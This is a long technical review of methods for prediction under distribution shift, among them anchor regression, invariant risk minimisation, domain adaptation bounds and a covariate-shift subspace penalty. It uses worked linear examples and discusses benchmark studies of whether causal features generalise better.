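Kostin and colleagues also tested their predictor on single-cell gene-expression data. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined ordinary cells with cells in which one of the three was knocked out, and the test data included knockouts of the other two in varying proportions.

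Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest error when the test data contained only the knockout from training. When the test data included other knockouts, both did worse than least squares, and Kostin and colleagues' predictor did best. Its lead grew with the share of new knockouts. These results are averages over the 28 genes. A knockout acts directly on a covariate, as the theory assumes, so the ranking might be different under a shift in a hidden common cause.

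### Invariant risk minimisation

These methods assume linear relationships between covariates that someone has already measured and named, an assumption that does not fit images well. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that learned to recognise cows partly by the green pasture behind them and failed on cows on beaches. No single pixel is a stable or an unstable covariate, so the model would have to learn a stable feature such as the animal's shape.

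Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a way to learn such features from several labelled environments. The model has two parts: a representation Φ, which could be a neural network, and a predictor w that uses its output. The aim is to minimise the total risk

Σ_e π_e R_e(w ∘ Φ),

where π_e is the share of the data from environment e, subject to one condition. The same w must be the best predictor based on Φ in every training environment. A representation that included the pasture would fail if the link between pasture and cows varied, because each environment would need a different w. In principle the developer does not have to draw a causal graph or say which features are stable.

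This problem is very hard to solve directly, since checking the condition for each Φ requires another optimisation in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore also proposed a simpler version, in which w is a single number fixed at 1. It requires that rescaling the predictions would not reduce the risk in any training environment. For squared error and a prediction f(X), this means that

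E_e[f(X)(Y − f(X))] = 0

in every environment e, so regressing Y on the prediction through the origin always gives a slope of 1. If the developer allows the condition to fail slightly, the permitted amount sets the balance between prediction and stability. A generous allowance leads back to ordinary training.

To apply this to the running example, take b = 0 and labelled data from two environments, in which H has variance 1 and 9. For a predictor p₁X1 + p₂X2, the condition is

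2p₁ + p₂λ = 2p₁² + p₂²(λ + 1),

where λ is the variance of H. It has to hold for both values of λ, so p₂ must be 0 or 1. If p₂ is 1, no real value of p₁ satisfies the equation. If p₂ is 0, p₁ must be 1 or 0. Apart from predicting zero for everybody, the only solution is to use X1 alone, which is the invariant-subspace predictor.

Invariant risk minimisation has a risk of 2 in the first environment and 10 in the second, while anchor regression with k = 9 has risks of 1.82 and 1.90. Invariant risk minimisation works as designed here, but its condition does not limit how large the remaining error can become.

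Ahuja and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that the ideal invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case risk. One assumption is that the mean and variance of Y given the representation are the same in every environment. The running example breaks this assumption because a shift in H changes the variance of Y given X1. Their result therefore covers a shift in a hidden common cause only if the shift leaves this variance unchanged.

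### When the condition fails to find stable features

The training environments may also be too few to separate the stable features from the unstable ones. Suppose that there are two hidden common causes, with

X2 = H1 + W2

X3 = H2 + W3

Y = X1 + H1 + H2 + U,

and X1 and the noise terms as before. H1 has variance 1 in the first environment and 9 in the second, while H2 has variance 9 in the first and 1 in the second. Least squares on the pooled data gives

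X1 + (5/6)(X2 + X3).

This predictor relies on both hidden causes, yet it meets the condition because the rise in one variance offsets the fall in the other. It also has the lowest total risk of all linear predictors, so invariant risk minimisation would select it, just as ordinary training would. Its risk is 2.67 in both training environments, compared with 11 for X1 alone. But in a new environment where both variances are 0.25, its risk is 2.40, compared with 1.5 for X1 alone. The predictor would have failed the condition in a third training environment where both variances were 1, because the slope there is about 0.77 instead of 1.

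Kostin and colleagues note that invariance methods often fail in new environments when the training data do not identify the true invariant predictor, citing *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) among other works. The number of environments needed can be large. Ahuja and colleagues prove their guarantees for a number on the order of nᵖ, where n is the number of covariates and p is the degree of the polynomials that generate the data. With 100 covariates and quadratic relationships, that is about 10,000 environments, ignoring constants. This many are sufficient for the proof, but fewer may be enough in practice.

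The guarantee is weakest for the nonlinear features that motivated the method. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Arjovsky and colleagues' main theorem on new environments requires both Φ and w to be linear and the training environments to be sufficiently diverse. The condition also constrains a flexible network only on the kinds of input that appear in training. A network could rely on shape for all of those images but on the background for a kind of image absent from training, and the training data could not distinguish it from a network that always used shape.

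### How much data the method needs

Ahuja and colleagues compared invariant risk minimisation with ordinary training, which minimises the average risk over all the training data. Under pure covariate shift, both methods converge to the same predictor, E[Y | X], and need similar amounts of data. A developer who is sure that P(Y | X) will stay the same therefore gains little from invariant risk minimisation, which is more complicated.

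The results differ when there is a hidden common cause or when some covariates are effects of Y. In the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues studied, ordinary training remains biased even with unlimited data, while invariant risk minimisation can get as close as desired to the stable predictor, given enough environments. If the condition may fail by up to ε, the distance from the stable predictor is at most of order √ε, and the number of samples needed is of order 1/ε². Halving the distance requires dividing ε by four, which by this bound takes 16 times as much data.

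They checked these results on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours. When the colour was confounded with the label, or was an effect of it, invariant risk minimisation did much better in new environments than ordinary training, which did poorly however much data it had. When the selection of images produced only a covariate shift, the two methods did about equally well.

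## What can be learned without labels from the new environment?

Anchor regression, DRIG and invariant risk minimisation learn from labelled data collected under different conditions. In domain adaptation, the only labels come from the source environment, so a method must assume something about how a change in the covariates relates to a change in the response.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result about this setting, building on their 2006 paper *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. It concerns classification, where a predictor's error is the share of cases it gets wrong. For every predictor h in a chosen class,

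err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + G + J.

G is a distance between the source and target covariate distributions. Any two predictors in the class disagree on some share of source cases and some share of target cases, and G is the largest difference between those two shares across all pairs. J is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single predictor in the class achieves.

The proof compares h with the predictor h\* that achieves J. In the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree, so err_T(h) is at most err_T(h\*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target. That rate is at most G higher than their rate of disagreement in the source, which is at most err_S(h) + err_S(h\*). Adding these up gives the bound.

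A developer can estimate the first two terms, because the source error requires only source labels and G requires only covariates. Ben-David and colleagues show that a closely related distance can be calculated from the error rate of a classifier trained to tell source cases from target cases. If the best such classifier does no better than guessing, this class of predictors cannot distinguish the two distributions.

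J, by contrast, can't be estimated without target labels, because it includes an error rate in the target. Ben-David and colleagues assume that J is small. They point out that if no predictor does well in both environments, nobody can hope to find a good target predictor by training on the source alone.

In the flu clinic example, this term can differ greatly between two cases with identical fever data. Suppose again that 50% of visitors have fever in the source and 62.5% in the target, and that the developers consider only rules that predict "flu" or "no flu" from fever. The rule that never predicts flu is wrong for 20% of source visitors, and G is 0.125, so the two terms that can be computed without target labels add up to 0.325. If the change was a covariate shift, the rule is wrong for 22.5% of target visitors, and J is 0.425. If it was a label shift, the rule is wrong for 60% of them,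 and J is 0.725.

The example also shows that the bound can be very loose. It is 0.75 in the first case and 1.05 in the second, where it is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. When the outcome is noisy, J includes the unavoidable errors of both environments.

### Matching the covariates can make things worse

Many methods try to make the first two terms small together by learning a representation φ(X) that predicts well in the source and has nearly the same distribution in both environments. Domain-adversarial methods train two networks against each other, where one learns the features and the other is trained to distinguish source cases from target cases. *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes the method of Sun and Saenko (2016), which minimises the distance between the covariance matrices of the source and target features.

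But J depends on the representation too, and it can rise while the other terms fall. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave a simple counterexample with one covariate:

- In the source, X is uniform between −1 and 0, and Y is 1 if X is above −1/2.
- In the target, X is uniform between 1 and 2, and Y is 1 if X is below 3/2.

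Predicting 1 when X is between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 otherwise, is always right in both environments, so J is zero. Suppose the representation adds 1 to every negative X and subtracts 1 from every positive X. The result is uniform between 0 and 1 in both environments, so the two distributions match exactly. But Y is now 1 for the upper half of the values in the source and for the lower half in the target. Any prediction for a given value is therefore right in one environment and wrong in the other, so a predictor's two error rates always add up to 1, and a predictor with no errors in the source gets every target case wrong.

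Before the transformation, a single rule labelled both environments correctly, so there was only covariate shift until the representation introduced concept shift. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) also warns that making a representation independent of the environment can increase concept shift. It proves that concept shift sets a lower limit on the sum of any model's training and test error, so a model that fits the training distribution perfectly must have some error on the test distribution.

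Matching also causes errors when the frequency of the outcome changes. A model built on a perfectly matched representation predicts flu equally often in both environments. If 20% of visitors have flu in the source and 60% in the target, the model's error rates in the two environments must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two outcome distributions. Their bound is weaker here, about 6%, and they note that it is not always the tightest possible. An appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a problem in which matching does worse than random guessing in the target, although ordinary training on the source would have worked.

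Zhao and colleagues then trained a domain-adversarial network to transfer digit recognition between three image collections in which digits occur with different frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This is what their theory predicts, though other kinds of overfitting to the source could produce a similar curve. A developer without target labels would not see the decline, so they would have no reason to stop training.

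Matching can still help if the unreliable covariate's distribution changes between the source and the target. In an example from *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020), two covariates each predict the class perfectly in the source, but only the second does so in the target. If both have the same distribution in the target as in the source, unlabelled data cannot show which one to use. If instead the first covariate is always zero in the target, only the second keeps its distribution, so a matching method would correctly choose it.

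Theoretical results on the value of unlabelled data are also mixed. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* describes settings in which a large unlabelled target sample provably reduces the number of source labels needed. It also proves that, even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) compares the problem to causal inference, where success often depends entirely on assumptions about things that cannot be observed.

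### Penalising the directions that shift

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues take their assumption from the linear causal model. If only the distribution of H changes, then any change in the second moments of the covariates must come from H:

D = Σ_T − Σ_S = Δ(Λ_T − Λ_S)Δᵀ.

A developer can compute D without labels, and D is non-zero only along the directions that H affects. The developer can therefore, without measuring H or Z, look for a good predictor that avoids those directions.

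The method searches for two things at once. One is a subspace of ℓ directions, which the columns of a d × ℓ matrix Q describe; these columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The other is a list α of ℓ coefficients, one for each direction, so that the predictor's coefficients on the original covariates are β = Qα. The method minimises

R_S(Qα) + ρ‖α‖² + (η/2)‖QᵀDQ‖².

The first term is the source risk. The second is a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. The third is the sum of the squared entries of QᵀDQ, the change in second moments within the chosen subspace. When η is zero, only the first two terms matter, and as η grows, the subspace moves away from the directions that shifted. This is a linear version of the matching methods above, with a distance much like Sun and Saenko's.

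The objective comes from an upper bound on the target risk. By Proposition 4, the target risk exceeds the source risk by ⟨β − β°, D(β − β°)⟩, where β° is the constant-risk predictor. The developer cannot calculate this because β° is unknown. But if H varies more in the target, then for any positive number ξ,

R_T(β) − R_S(β) ≤ (1 + ξ)⟨β, Dβ⟩ + (1 + 1/ξ)⟨β°, Dβ°⟩.

The last term does not depend on β, so it makes no difference to which predictor is best. For the term before it, substitute β = Qα and apply two standard inequalities:

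⟨β, Dβ⟩ ≤ ‖α‖² ‖QᵀDQ‖ ≤ (ζ/2)‖α‖⁴ + (1/2ζ)‖QᵀDQ‖²,

for any positive ζ. This gives a penalty on the coefficients and a penalty on the shift within the subspace. The bound has the fourth power of ‖α‖ and the objective has the square, which turns the search for α into an ordinary ridge regression. Strictly speaking, then, the objective resembles the bound but is not equal to it.

A more important change came in the first inequality. The true excess depends on how far β is from β°, whereas the bound depends on how far β is from zero. In the running example with b = 0, the safest coefficient on X2 is 1, but the bound treats 0 as the safest. The source-best predictor has a target risk of 3.5, but the bound is 19.5 even with the best choice of ξ. Keeping coefficients small in the directions that shifted is cautious when nothing is known about where β° lies, but it can move the predictor away from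 β°.

### The same data with two different outcomes

The next table applies the method to the running example with b = −0.9, keeping one direction and using no ridge penalty. The last column is for the earlier rival model, in which H affects X2 but not Y:

Y = X1 − 0.4X2 + U′,

where U′ has variance 1.5. The two models differ only in their target labels, so the method returns the same predictor for both.

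| Weight η | Coefficient on X2 | Source risk | Target risk, H affects Y | Target risk, H does not affect Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.33 | 1.51 | 2.96 | 1.56 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 1.90 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 1.68 | 2.01 | 2.39 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 3.10 |

A higher η nearly halves the target risk if H confounds the relationship, but the same η doubles the risk if H does not. Even with confounding, a higher η does not always help. If b were 0, the target risk would rise from 3.5 to 10 as η grew.

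Some concept shifts do not change the distribution of the covariates. Suppose that H keeps its variance of 1 but its direct effect on Y changes from 1 to −1. The best coefficient on X2 falls from b + 0.5 to b − 0.5, but D is zero, so the penalty is zero for every subspace and the method reduces to ridge regression. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that only the distribution of H can change.

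A developer can test whether the covariates have shifted without labels from the new environment. The developer measures the difference between the source and target second-moment matrices, then shuffles the cases between source and target many times, recalculating the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones, it is probably not an accident of sampling. The test cannot detect confounding, because the covariate shift it measures is the same in both models in the table.

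### The algorithm

The objective has no simple formula for its minimum, because Q has to keep its columns perpendicular and of length one. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues use a version of gradient descent that respects this constraint. It starts from any suitable Q and repeats four steps:

1. **Solve for the coefficients.** With Q fixed, the best α is the ridge-regression solution, α = (QᵀΣ_SQ + ρI)⁻¹QᵀE_S[XY].
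2. **Calculate and project the gradient.** The gradient with respect to Q is (Σ_SQα − E_S[XY])αᵀ + ηDQQᵀDQ. Multiplying it by I − QQᵀ removes the part that lies inside the current subspace, which leaves a matrix G that describes how to tilt the subspace.
3. **Take a step and restore the constraint.** Moving to Q − tG spoils the lengths and angles of the columns. Multiplying the result by (I + t²GᵀG)^(−1/2) repairs them, a step that mathematicians call a retraction.
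4. **Choose the step size t by line search**, which means trying different values until the objective falls by enough.

The second step can safely treat α as fixed, even though α depends on Q. Since α is already the best choice for this Q, a small change in α has no first-order effect on the objective. The third step should subtract tG; the published listing adds it, which would raise the objective.

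The procedure stops where the projected gradient is zero. This point may not be the best subspace, because the objective can have several local minima.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 says that this hardly matters when η is large, because nearly every stopping point avoids the directions that H reaches. Take the smallest angle between the learned subspace and those directions. Its cosine is 0 if the two are perpendicular and 1 if they share a direction, and the theorem states that

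cosine⁶ ≤ constant / (ρη²).

The cosine therefore shrinks at least as fast as η^(−1/3), so multiplying η by eight halves its upper bound. In the table above, raising η from 1 to 10 reduces the cosine from 0.19 to 0.10, which is close to this rate. Unlike in Propositions 1 to 3, Z and H may shift the covariates in overlapping directions here.

The theorem requires the ridge weight ρ to be positive and the directions in Δ to have length one and be perpendicular to one another. The learned subspace must also not contain, or come too close to containing, a direction that H reaches. In the running example, this last condition excludes a point very near X2 where the gradient vanishes. The penalty is close to its maximum there, so a descent method would be unlikely to stop at that point.

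H must also vary more in the target along every direction it reaches. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues state this assumption for every direction of X. Taken literally, that would leave no stable direction to find, but their proof needs the assumption only for the directions of H. They say more general results are possible.

The earlier example with two hidden common causes shows what can happen without this condition. The variance of H1 rose from 1 to 9 while that of H2 fell from 9 to 1. The sum X2 + X3 has the same variance in both environments even though H1 and H2 both affect it, so a subspace that includes it can have a penalty of zero. If the method keeps one direction with a very large η and hardly any ridge penalty, it selects X1 + (5/6)(X2 + X3), the same predictor that invariant risk minimisation selected. On this target, the predictor has a risk of 2.67, compared with 4.32 for the source-best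 predictor. But it depends on both hidden causes, so it could perform badly under a different shift.

Theorem 2 turns the result about angles into one about risk. At any stopping point that meets the same conditions, and for any positive ε,

R_T(β) − R_S(β) ≤ (1 + ε)⟨β°, Dβ°⟩ + C(1 + 1/ε) / (ρ^(4/3) η^(2/3)),

where C does not depend on ρ, η or ε. The second term vanishes as η grows. The factor 1 + ε, which the paper's introduction leaves out, slows the approach to the limit. To bring the first term down to ⟨β°, Dβ°⟩ the developer has to let ε shrink as η grows, and the best compromise leaves an excess that falls only as η^(−1/3).

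Theorem 3 bounds the error from using finite samples. If there are n labelled source cases and n unlabelled target cases, and all variables are bounded, the subspace that minimises the estimated objective has a true objective value within order (1 + ηℓ)/√n of the minimum, ignoring logarithms and a factor that grows as ρ shrinks. A stronger stability penalty therefore requires more data, and doubling η can require up to four times as many cases for the same accuracy. The bound applies to the value of the objective, not the target risk, and it assumes that the estimated objective is minimised globally, though the algorithm may not find that minimum.

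### How good is a "nearly ideal" gap?

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues say Theorem 2 shows that the method achieves a "nearly ideal gap" between target and source risk. The ideal is the lowest gap among predictors that avoid every direction H reaches. Dβ is zero for these predictors, so they all have the same gap, ⟨β°, Dβ°⟩.

This gap was 8 in the running example with b = 0. Predictors outside this group can have a much smaller gap. In that case, it is 2 for the source-best predictor and zero for the constant-risk predictor.

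A predictor that always predicts zero also belongs to the group, so it has an ideal gap too. With b = 0, its risk is 4 in the source and 12 in the target. The guarantee tightens as ρ grows partly because a heavy ridge penalty pushes every coefficient towards zero. A small gap is valuable only if the source risk is also low. Theorem 2 does not limit the source risk, so the source-risk term in the objective has to keep the predictor useful.

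### How large the subspace can be

The developer also has to choose ℓ, the number of directions to keep. If H reaches r of the d dimensions and ℓ is greater than d − r, every ℓ-dimensional subspace contains a direction that H reaches, because two subspaces whose dimensions add up to more than d must share a direction. Theorem 1 then no longer applies.

When discussing the limit of large η, Dharmakeerthi and colleagues require ℓ to be greater than k, the number of directions in which Z acts. This is safe only if ℓ is at most d − r. When Z and H together span the whole space, k equals d − r, so any ℓ greater than k is too large.

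In the running example, the method can keep only one direction. If it keeps two, Q spans the whole space, the penalty is the same for every Q, and η has no effect. In principle, a developer could find r by counting the directions in which the second moments differ. But with real data, sampling error makes the second moments differ slightly in every direction, so small real shifts are hard to tell from noise.

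### Results on four data sets

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues tried the method on four data sets, each of which they divided into two environments.

| Data | Response | Source | Target | Covariates | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European regions | Economic output | Rural | Urban | 5 | 3 |
| Forest fires, Portugal | Burned area | Other months | June to August | 7 | 5 |
| Bike rentals, Washington, D.C. | Rentals per hour | Spring workdays | Autumn workdays | 6 | 5 |
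| Wine | Quality | White | Red | 11 | 7 |

By the counting argument, these choices make it possible to avoid at most two hidden directions in the first two data sets, one in the bike data and four in the wine data.

For the European regions, Dharmakeerthi and colleagues chose ℓ, ρ and η using labels from about 20% of the urban regions, so the results don't show what the method can do without any target labels. Putting more weight on stability improved predictions for urban regions. When they kept only one direction, a larger η moved most of the weight onto historical institutions, the variable that Tabellini had argued was a valid instrument. This is encouraging because the method had no information about which covariate was the instrument, though Dharmakeerthi and colleagues do not claim that it recovers instruments in general.

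A developer with some target labels could also train on them directly. Ben-David and colleagues analysed a classifier that minimises a weighted average of its errors on a large source sample and a small target sample. The best weight depends on the sample sizes and the distance between the environments. When they classified the sentiment of texts, intermediate weights did better than using only source data, using only target data, or weighting every case equally.

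For the other three data sets, Dharmakeerthi and colleagues proposed tuning rules that need no target labels:

- Combine the source and target covariates, find their principal components, and set ℓ to the smallest number of components that explains, say, 90% of the variance.
- Standardise the source covariates and set ρ to about a tenth of R_S(β_S)/‖β_S‖², where β_S is the source-best predictor.
- Choose η so that the stability penalty is comparable in size to the other terms. The first step is to find the smallest value that ‖QᵀDQ‖² can take, but the paper does not explain how to calculate η from it.

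The rule for ℓ is unrelated to d − r. In the running example, with equal numbers of source and target cases, X1 has a variance of 2 in the combined data and X2 has a variance of 6. The first component explains 75% of the total, so the rule would keep both directions and switch off the stability penalty. A hidden cause that varies a lot adds variance to the directions it affects, and principal component analysis ranks directions by variance.

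These rules set ρ and η to about 2 and 15 for the forest fires, 3 and 500 for the bikes, and 7 and 1,000 for the wine. With these settings, the method had a lower target risk than the source-best predictor on all three data sets. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues introduced the rules and tested them on the same data, so a test on other data would be more convincing.

They also tried many other combinations of ρ and η. For every ρ, some range of η beat the source-best predictor. Some combinations brought no improvement on the forest-fire and bike data, but all of them improved predictions on the wine data, even those with the weakest stability penalties. Part of the gain on the wine data may therefore come from the ridge penalty or from using fewer dimensions, both of which can help without any confounding. Nobody has established the causal structure of these three data sets, so it is also unclear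 whether a hidden common cause produced the shifts.

As η increased, the target risk often fell and then rose again, most clearly in the forest fires and wine datasets. The target risk is the source risk plus the gap between the two, and the source risk rose steadily while the gap mostly shrank. The running example behaves the same way when b is −1.2. The best coefficient on X2 is then −0.7 in the source and −0.3 in the target. Increasing η moves the fitted coefficient from −0.7 towards zero, so the target risk falls from 3.5 to about 1.9 near −0.3, then rises to 2.8. Without target labels, a developer can measure the rise in source risk but can't tell which η gives the lowest target risk.

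## Do stable predictors do better on real data?

Each experiment by Dharmakeerthi and colleagues used one source and one target. Stable predictors are meant to protect against unexpectedly poor performance on a new target, and testing whether they do requires results from several targets.

### Bike rentals across the seasons

Subbaswamy and colleagues ran such a test on 17,379 hourly bike rental records covering two years. They treated each season as an environment and predicted the square root of the rental count from temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed. Each season was the source in turn, with the other three as targets, which gave twelve source-target pairs. They trained on 80% of the source records and tested on the remaining 20%, repeating this over 100 random splits.

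They compared two random forests, which average many decision trees. One used all four measurements, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, the subset that the method from *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* had selected as stable.

| Model | Median error in the source | Average error in the targets | Range of target errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four measurements | 37 | 51 | 105 |
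| Humidity and wind speed | 41 | 58 | 35 |

The full model had lower error than the stable model in the source and lower average error in the targets, but its target errors had a range three times as wide (105 versus 35). Squared error cannot be negative, so the full model's worst target error was at least 105. The stable model's target errors averaged 58, so its worst was at most 58 + 35 = 93. A rental company that cares about its typical forecast would therefore choose the full model, while one that most needs to avoid a very bad season might choose the stable one.

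Subbaswamy and colleagues gave the stable model an advantage by choosing its covariates using held-out data from all four seasons. A developer with data from only one season could not have done this. The stable model still had the higher average error.

Nobody knows the causal graph for these data, so the result is not evidence about hidden common causes in particular. Both covariates that the stable model leaves out are temperatures, and temperature is what differs most between seasons. Winter training data contain few warm hours, and a forest trained on them predicts roughly the same number of rentals for any temperature above those in the data. That would produce large errors in summer even if the relationship between weather and rentals never changed.

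### Sixteen tasks with causal features

Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran a much larger test in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a collection of tasks, each with a shift between environments.

They used published research and expert advice to sort the features (the covariates) of each task into overlapping sets:

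- A **causal** feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature.
- The **arguably causal** set adds features that affect the outcome but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect it.
- The **full** set contains every feature, whatever its causal role.

For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, meaning that diabetes helps to cause them.

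The sets differed greatly in size, as these six tasks show.

| Task | Target environment | Causal features | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Unemployment | People with no high school diploma | 11 | 21 | 26 |
| Voting | The South | 8 | 36 | 54 |
| Hypertension | People who are overweight or obese | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |
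| Correct answers in an online course | Other schools | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for robustness. For each method, they tried 50 settings and kept the most accurate one on held-out source data, so no target data influenced the choice.

In all 16 tasks, the full set gave the highest accuracy in both the source and the target, within the margin of error. The arguably causal set also did at least as well as the causal set in all 16. In seven tasks, the models with causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone.

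Using the causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy on moving to the target either. The full set lost significantly less accuracy than the causal set in seven tasks. Nastl and Hardt found one task, predicting death in hospital, where the causal set lost less, but the model in that task predicted the same outcome for every patient. The losses for the full and arguably causal sets were too close to tell apart in 15 tasks.

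Five tasks also had anti-causal features, which should be fragile because the outcome may affect them differently in each environment. On their own, these features predicted no better in the source than always guessing the most common outcome, and in two of the tasks they predicted extremely badly in the target. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved target accuracy in all five.

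Methods that look for stability automatically did no better. Eight tasks had enough source environments for invariant risk minimisation and four other causal methods, and none of these methods beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction could run on six tasks and identified causes in only one. In the other five, hidden common causes may have shifted, in which case every subset of the covariates can fail the test. Alternatively, several subsets may have passed but had no covariate in common.

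Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few wrong labels could explain their result. They removed causal features one at a time and, in most tasks, also tried 500 random subsets of the features. Almost none of these subsets beat the full set. But 23 features have more than eight million subsets, so this check could easily miss a good one.

The online course was the exception. Every random subset that beat the full set there left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding. This skill is almost certainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly, so removing it should not have helped if causes were always the stable features. Nastl and Hardt do not explain this result. Perhaps schools teach skills at different times, so the same question is easy at one school and hard at another.

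### What the result means for hidden common causes

The running example can produce the same pattern. If b is zero, X1 is the only causal feature, and a model that uses it alone has a risk of 2 in the source and 10 in the target. A model that uses both features has risks of 1.5 and 3.5. The full model is more accurate in both environments, and its risk rises less from source to target. This matches what Nastl and Hardt found, even though the whole shift in the example comes from a hidden common cause. Their result therefore does not show that hidden common causes are rare.

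If b is not zero, both covariates are causes and the two models are identical. Sorting features into causal and non-causal then cannot protect against confounding, because the coefficient on a causal feature can still be biased.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple reason why the full set of features does so well. Under pure covariate shift, the environments differ only in how common each kind of case is, so the best classifier in one is the best in all of them, and a developer should approximate it using every available feature.

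Classification accuracy can also hide a concept shift. In the flu clinic, the chance of flu given fever fell from 30% to 10%. The best yes-or-no prediction for visitors with fever is "no flu" in both environments, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, even though the old estimate of a 30% chance of flu is now badly wrong. That error would matter to a hospital that ranks patients by risk, though perhaps not to one that only needs a yes or no. Nastl and Hardt obtained the same findings with balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight, but this measure also depends only on the final yes or no.

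### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the test had used the wrong features. They looked again at Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift for three tasks where causal features had done especially badly: income, public health insurance and voting.

Many of the causal features in these plots had the largest concept shifts. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and two measures of disability in the insurance task. Many features outside the causal sets shifted very little or not at all, so a model that used every feature had some reliable information that the causal model lacked.

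Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some features or had unmeasured confounders in their data. They point out that the theory guarantees stability only for the relationship between an outcome and all of its causes. Nastl and Hardt could include only the recorded causes, and the missing ones may well differ between environments.

The effects themselves may also differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt classed race as a cause of income because of discrimination, and there is little reason to expect the same amount of discrimination everywhere. They also mention that smaller classes may improve teaching results in Tennessee but much less so in California. Correctly labeling such a feature as causal would not make it stable.

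Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation to show when causal features win. They generated the outcome as

y = ax + s⟨b, r⟩ + noise,

where x is the feature they call causal, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. A linear regression on all the features did better in testing when s stayed at 1. When s changed to −1, a regression on x alone did better.

Suppose that x and r are independent with mean zero, the noise has variance 1, and ⟨b, r⟩ has variance v. With unlimited training data, the full model has a test risk of 1 + (1 − s)²v and the model with x alone has a risk of 1 + s²v. Dropping r is therefore better once s falls below one half, which means the association has to lose more than half of its strength. The running example had the same threshold, since dropping X2 helped when its best coefficient moved more than halfway to zero.

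The simulation shows that dropping a feature helps when its coefficient reverses, whatever the feature's causal role. It does not really compare causes with non-causes, though, because the equation generates y from r, which makes r as much a cause of y as x is. If s multiplied x instead, the "non-causal" features would do better.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say their findings are consistent with the theory but indicate that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. Machlanski and colleagues' evidence supports that reading. Nastl and Hardt give good reason to doubt that a developer can make a model robust by asking experts which features are causes and discarding the rest. The reply gives good reason not to extend this conclusion to features that have been found to be stable. But finding stable features takes labelled data from several environments,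 and a developer who has such data can select features by their measured stability without knowing which are causes.

### Benchmarks in which stability cannot help

Earlier comparisons on images and tables had also found that no method for generalising to new environments consistently beat ordinary training. *Spawrious* (2023) raised another criticism, that most of the image collections in DomainBed, a standard set of tests for these methods, were not designed to contain misleading correlations. For example, the test images in one collection of satellite photographs were taken several years after the training images, but nothing reversed the correlations a model could have learned.

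On many of these benchmarks, models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this pattern is a sign of an unsuitable benchmark rather than evidence that misleading correlations do little harm in practice. If the correlations that help in the source also help in the target, a method that removes them can only lower target accuracy.

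Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, had already proposed that the non-causal correlations in a suitable benchmark should reverse in the target, or become much weaker relative to the noise. They showed that benchmarks with this reversal do not have a strong positive relationship between source and target accuracy.

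The running example shows why a hidden common cause is not enough to meet the condition. When b = 0, raising a model's coefficient on X2 from 0 to 0.5 lowers its risk from 2 to 1.5 in the source and from 10 to 3.5 in the target, so the models that do better in one environment also do better in the other. When b = −0.9, moving the coefficient from 0 to −0.4 lowers the source risk from 1.82 to 1.50 but raises the target risk from 1.90 to 3.50. The shift in H is the same in both cases, but only the second would count as a suitable benchmark.

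This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training is robust, but it does not establish that stable methods are useful, because benchmarks chosen for having harmful reversals cannot be used to estimate how often such reversals occur.

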